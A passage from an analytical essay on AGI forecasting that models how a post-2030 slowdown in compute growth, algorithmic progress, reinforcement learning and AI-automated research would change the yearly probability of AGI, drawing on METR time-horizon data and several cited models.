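The cause of the slowdown also matters. A war over Taiwan or a shortage of chipmaking machines would slow compute growth even if AI were earning trillions, so it would be little evidence about the requirement, and the 1.4% figure would be closer to right. Weak revenue would be evidence that AGI is further off, though not conclusive, because AI could be near AGI and still struggle to find customers for a few years. Most forecasts of a taper to about 1.55-fold rest largely on limits to chip supply, which suggests a fairly weak link between the slowdown and the requirement if they prove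 right.

### Is compute the right thing to be uncertain about?

Some researchers think that no amount of compute is enough without ideas that nobody has had yet. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 exchange with the researcher Abram, Tsvi argues that a very strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a long and rich search and of which people have found few. He thinks the performance of existing AI is weak evidence that it has what such a mind needs, because it does poorly on truly novel tasks and needs far more data than a person. On this view, asking how many FLOP AGI takes with today's algorithms is like asking in 1900 how large an engine was needed to fly, before anyone knew how to build an aeroplane. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar objection to Cotra's report, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario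 Analysis* notes that a breakthrough could make estimates of the requirement obsolete.

Abram agreed that the models of the time had these weaknesses but doubted they were fundamental. AI companies had already changed their methods twice when plain scaling looked limited, first by training models on human feedback and then by rewarding chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. They can keep trying until something works. Abram cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers reached roughly GPT-2's level of language ability with about as much text as a person learns from, and noted that larger models generally use data more efficiently. If so, scaling may close some of the gaps that Tsvi attributes to missing ideas.

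Alexander's review gives the compute view some support. Up to early 2026, AI had improved roughly in line with effective compute, without the paradigm change that Yudkowsky expected. But this evidence covers only progress below AGI, so we can't tell from it whether the same relation holds all the way there.

A forecaster who accepts part of the objection can keep the distribution and put more weight on its last category, requirements beyond all of Cotra's anchors. She gave this category 10%, and someone persuaded by Tsvi might give it 50%. Slower compute growth would then reduce only the yearly probability that comes from the other 50%. If new ideas arrive at a steady yearly rate regardless of compute growth, the yearly probability they contribute would not fall.

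## Does algorithmic progress slow along with compute?

Better algorithms add to effective compute, so the drops calculated from training compute alone are correct only if algorithms stop improving, or if algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion as compute growth. If algorithms keep improving at their old pace, the yearly probability falls much less.

At the growth rates Todd gives in 80,000 Hours, compute adds 0.60 OOMs a year and algorithms add 0.48, for a total of 1.08 OOMs of effective compute a year. The table shows how much of that growth remains when compute growth slows.

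| Compute growth a year | Effective OOMs a year if algorithms keep improving threefold | Share of old pace | Effective OOMs a year if algorithms slow in proportion | Share of old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.08 | 100% | 1.08 | 100% |
| 2x | 0.78 | 72% | 0.54 | 50% |
| 1.55x | 0.67 | 62% | 0.34 | 32% |
| 1.3x | 0.59 | 55% | 0.20 | 19% |
| No growth (hard stall) | 0.48 | 44% | 0 | 0% |

Under a flat distribution over effective compute, the yearly probability of AGI falls in proportion to the growth rate of effective compute. Several forecasts put compute growth in the 2030s at about 1.55-fold a year. At that rate, the yearly probability falls to 62% of its old level if algorithmic progress keeps its pace, and to 32% if it slows along with compute. That gap is about as wide as the one between the highest and lowest compute forecasts.

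### A model in which algorithms depend on compute

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker make the case for proportional slowing in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model has two equations. One turns effective compute into a time horizon:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon at a 50% success rate, C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for how good the algorithms are. F can be any smooth function. The other equation describes how fast algorithms improve:

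dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, which researchers use to try out ideas. The exponent λ sets how much extra experimental compute helps. If λ is 1, doubling experimental compute doubles progress, and if λ is smaller, the gain is smaller. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a constant amount of experimental compute would improve algorithms by the same percentage every year. In the model, β is above 0, so each further percentage gain takes more experimental compute than the last.

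Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

So algorithms improve steadily only while experimental compute keeps growing, and if the growth rate of that compute halves, the rate of algorithmic progress eventually halves too. The paper cites an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. At that value, fourfold yearly growth in experimental compute would make algorithms 3.7 times better each year, slightly more than Todd's threefold.

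If training and experimental compute grow in step, the two equations combine into

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate it at 0.454. Everything on the right except compute growth is constant, so halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon. At fourfold growth, these figures make the horizon double every 6.8 months, close to the seven months that METR measured for 2019–2025. At twofold growth, it doubles every 13.6 months.

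The model leaves out researchers. In a variant that includes them, algorithmic progress depends about one-third on experimental compute and two-thirds on research staff, and OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. If compute growth halves and hiring continues, the growth of the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. If compute stopped growing while hiring continued, it would fall by about 90%. Including staff makes little difference because staff has grown much more slowly than compute and has no effect on training compute, which accounts for half or more of past progress. If hiring slows along with compute, which is plausible because the same investors pay for both, the variant gives the same result as the original model.

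### What the data test

The paper's experiment with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models tests only the first equation, because the algorithms stay the same within each family. After allowing a separate starting level for each family and benchmark, a single slope on logarithmic scales explains 90.6% of the remaining variation across 30 data points.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker then corrected for Meta's use of the same text to train every size of Llama by counting only the compute that a well-balanced run would have needed to reach the same error. This raised the share to 94.9%. A line that flattens as compute grows fits slightly better, at 97.2%. If the line does flatten, a slowdown causes longer delays.

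None of this tests whether better algorithms come from experimental compute. Compute, staff and algorithms all grew at fairly steady rates from 2018 to 2025, so the data fit a model that attributes progress to any of them. The data also leave the rate of algorithmic progress very uncertain. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. With γ at 0.454, that takes roughly 14-fold growth in effective compute, so if compute grew fourfold, algorithms must have contributed about 3.4-fold. The paper's own estimate is 3.5-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. If algorithms kept their pace through a hard stall, progress would continue at a third of its old rate at the low end of that interval and at almost three-quarters at the high end.

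### Faster progress without faster compute growth

Since 2024 the time horizon has grown faster than the proportional model predicts. METR (2026) estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023 on a revised set of tasks, and Todd estimates that it has doubled every four months since 2024. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. By that measure, the model predicts that the time horizon should have grown half as fast as before.

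The model concerns the compute that AI companies use for research and training, though, so chip sales are the wrong measure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. In the model, the time horizon's doubling time falls from seven months to four only if compute growth rises from fourfold to about elevenfold a year. Anthropic comes closest, but its compute is growing only about fivefold a year, since its spending on compute has been quadrupling each year and each dollar buys about 30% more. Something other than faster compute growth must have sped up the growth of the time horizon.

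Reinforcement learning is the most likely cause of the speed-up that began in 2024, because companies could scale it up from almost nothing, which they can do only once. Suppose it took 1% of training compute in 2024 and 50% in 2026, while total training compute grew 16-fold. Compute for reinforcement learning would then have grown 800-fold in two years, or about 28-fold per year.

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov doubted that reinforcement learning creates new abilities. He cited an experiment that counted a task as solved if a model succeeded in at least one of several attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat the original model when given few attempts, but the original model overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, and more training did not increase the number of attempts it needed to do so. This suggested that the training mostly made existing abilities more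 reliable. Later results in mathematics are evidence against such a low limit on what the training can achieve. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of its hardest tier in September 2026.

If one-time growth in reinforcement learning explains the speed-up, the drop after 2030 is larger than the slowdown in compute alone implies. The time horizon's doubling time would first return from four months to about seven, and halving compute growth would then lengthen it to about 14. The time horizon would then grow at less than a third of its present rate.

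Part of the speed-up may also come from how METR measures the time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 managed tasks of a few minutes, so the models that followed it passed through this easier range early. This cannot explain the whole speed-up, because horizons kept rising quickly afterwards and passed 16 hours in 2026.

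Errors in timing the people who attempted the tasks affect the horizons more than the pace at which they grow. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed attempts and for tasks that few people tried, the horizons changed a good deal, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The choice of tasks matters more, since METR's switch to its revised set shortened the doubling time from 165 days to 131.

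It is less clear that the faster pace extends to ordinary work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on the tasks its staff give to AI. The length of tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend implies. The data cover only four months, but they come from the kind of work that AGI has to do.

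### How far progress trails compute

The proportional model assumes that algorithmic progress adjusts immediately when compute growth changes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker justify this by calculating that, at the current rate of compute growth, half of the adjustment takes only months. The commenter on Nesov's post expects a lag of two or three years, partly because developers have to find data for much larger training runs and partly because researchers can keep making discoveries with the same computers for a while before returns diminish.

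The model's second equation can represent this lag. If experimental compute stops growing, algorithms keep improving, but more and more slowly. The rate falls to half its original value after one halving time, a third after two, and a fifth after four. With a halving time of 2.5 years, the middle of the commenter's guess, algorithms that had been improving threefold a year would add 1.9 OOMs in the decade after a stall, compared with 4.8 OOMs at the old pace.

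The table applies the same assumption to an immediate drop from fourfold growth to each slower rate. It shows the new growth rate of effective compute as a share of the old rate.

| Compute growth after the drop | At first | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 72% | 61% | 55% | 52% | 50% |
| 1.55x | 62% | 47% | 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 1.3x | 55% | 38% | 29% | 24% | 19% |
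| No growth (hard stall) | 44% | 25% | 15% | 9% | 0% |

At twofold growth, most of the difference between the two assumptions about algorithms disappears within five years. At 1.3-fold growth, this takes longer, because algorithmic progress adjusts more slowly when compute grows slowly. In every row, the fall is sudden at first, when compute's own contribution shrinks, and then gradual as algorithmic progress slows. A taper in compute growth would make the initial drop gradual too.

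Under the commenter's guess, half of the adjustment takes about two years at twofold growth. If the lag is only a few months, the last column applies almost from the start. Nobody has measured the lag, because compute growth at the leading companies has not yet slowed sharply for long enough.

### Todd's three to five years

Todd estimates in 80,000 Hours that two years of progress at the earlier pace would take three to five years once compute growth slows, or five to seven if workforce growth also slowed. He assumes that chip production grows about 20% a year and chips become about 30% more efficient each year, so compute grows about 50% a year. The table shows how long the same progress would take under four assumptions about algorithms, if compute had previously grown threefold a year (his figure for total compute) or fourfold (his figure for training compute). The middle rows use the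 variant of the model that includes staff.

| Assumption about algorithms | Years for two years' progress, from threefold compute growth | From fourfold compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| Keep improving threefold a year | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Depend on compute and staff, and staff keeps growing 1.6-fold | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Depend on compute and staff, and staff growth falls to 1.2-fold | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Slow in proportion to compute | 5.4 | 6.8 |

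Todd's range of three to five years covers the first two rows, and his range of five to seven covers the last two, so his figures are consistent with a model in which algorithmic progress depends on both compute and people. But three years, the low end of his first range, requires algorithms to keep improving at almost their full pace while compute growth slows. That conflicts with his statement that slower compute growth will slow algorithmic progress. Someone who accepts that statement should expect four or five years, even if companies keep hiring.

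### Ideas that arrive at a steady rate

A new idea might lead to AGI without much more compute. If such breakthroughs are about equally likely every year, they add a constant amount to the conditional yearly probability, and slower compute growth does not reduce that amount.

The rate is a guess. One forecaster on an online forum estimated about an 8% yearly chance of a breakthrough that would lead, within a year or two, to AI that writes code better than any person. Another participant in the discussion gave only 0.3% a year for 2025–2027. AI that can outdo every programmer may still fall short of AGI, so assuming that half of the breakthroughs in the higher estimate lead to AGI gives 4% a year. The table adds these rates to the worked example, in which compute alone gives a yearly probability of 6% at fourfold growth, and shows how far the conditional yearly probability drops when growth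 slows.

| Compute growth | No breakthroughs | 0.3% a year | 4% a year | 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 50% | 48% | 30% | 20% |
| 1.3x | 81% | 77% | 48% | 33% |
| No growth (hard stall) | 100% | 95% | 59% | 41% |

A rate of 4% removes about two-fifths of the drop in each row, while 0.3% makes almost no difference. This result depends on the rate staying constant. Todd counts a new driver of progress, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, every one or two years, and a more fundamental advance, such as deep learning or the transformer (the design behind today's language models), about every ten years. He expects researchers to keep finding new drivers as long as the compute and talent going into AI continue to rise. If ideas get harder to find, a workforce that has stopped growing will find them less and less often.

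Many ideas also become useful only once there is enough compute to try them. In the comments on his later post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, Nesov remarks that in some sense it took more than 60 years to invent the transformer. A commenter objects that even a minimal transformer needs tens of millions of parameters, so nobody could have used one until computers were fast enough. Under a taper, the compute available for experiments keeps rising, so old ideas that had needed too much compute would still become practical, though at longer intervals. The 4% and 8% columns are probably too generous for a long period of slow growth, especially after a stall.

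### AI that does AI research

AI could replace the researchers that companies can no longer hire. The best evidence that it already speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal benchmark results, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

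METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively credits AI with about 80% of it. Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR also warns that the benchmarks favour work that is easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot settle these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says that publishing it could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

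The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimates rose within weeks, from at least 1.5 times in one Anthropic model's documentation to 1.7 in another's, and then to 1.9 once METR counted unreleased models. He concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and no other change in pace. Todd thinks the leading explanation for Mythos is a larger initial training run, in which case compute would explain the jump.

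The companies' own measures are harder to interpret. According to Todd, Anthropic employees reported in surveys that their coding had sped up 1.25 times and, seven months later, 4 times, while OpenAI says its best internal model can do the work of a human intern. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Faster coding also speeds up research less than the coding figures suggest. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes ten times faster, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

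METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, covers the abilities that matter most for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Choosing what to study is a similar task, so the need for human judgment may limit the pace of research for some time, even if AI writes all the code.

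#### Whether automated research still needs compute growth

Training compute is only part of what a company spends on research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 and concludes that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. If labour and experimental compute rose by the same proportion, labour would account for 55% of the gain that METR credits to AI, or 44% of the total, which fits his conclusion.

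By the same formula, doubling the speed of progress with no extra compute takes 3.5 times as much research labour. If compute grows in proportion to labour, it takes only twice as much. Some of the speed-up would fade if experimental compute became scarce. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but said it was not confident about that.

Nesov reaches a stronger conclusion in *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI). He expects language models to be able to automate the building of their successors in 2028–2032. Each round of learning would still take weeks to months, because replacing people does not shorten training runs. Compute would be growing slowly by then, so the rounds could not get much faster. Nesov thinks they might become a thousand times faster only once robots have built enough factories to expand chip production,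 by 2044–2050. He presents this timeline as an upper limit and gives even odds that AI takes off by 2032.

One commenter on the post claims that more than 90% of algorithmic progress follows from growth in compute, while another thinks the data make the argument look stronger than it is. The staff variant of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model allows a rough test of Nesov's view. If AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers grows with compute and algorithmic efficiency, then better algorithms supply more researchers, who find better algorithms. With the paper's figures for OpenAI, this loop settles at a steady rate where algorithms improve 2.6 times as fast as compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

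| Compute growth a year | Pace of progress with automated research, as a share of the pace with human researchers at fourfold compute growth |
|---|---|
| 4x | 236% |
| 2x | 118% |
| 1.55x | 75% |
| 1.3x | 45% |
| No growth (hard stall) | 0% eventually |

Automated research more than makes up for a fall in compute growth to twofold and offsets much of a fall to 1.55-fold. But progress still depends on compute growth, because halving that growth halves the pace of progress. Nesov's argument and this calculation both support that conclusion.

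The loop would not level off if better algorithms also made each AI researcher sufficiently more capable. On the same figures, progress would sustain itself without any growth in compute if each tenfold improvement in algorithms multiplied total research labour by about 37, which means ten times as many AI researchers, each doing the work of 3.7 old ones. This scenario is known as a software-only singularity, and the main dispute about it is whether such gains are realistic. The original model excludes it by assuming that only compute limits research.

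Faster research before the slowdown would also shift probability toward earlier years. At twice the old pace from the end of 2026, effective compute would grow by about 8.6 OOMs by the end of 2030, compared with 4.3 at the old pace. Many more forecasts would place AGI within that range, so the yearly probability would be higher before 2030, leaving less for later. If AGI still had not arrived, the speed-up would probably have faded, or AGI would need far more effective compute. A forecaster who trusts METR's estimate should therefore expect the yearly probability to fall more steeply after 2030, unless research becomes so automated that progress no longer depends on compute growth.
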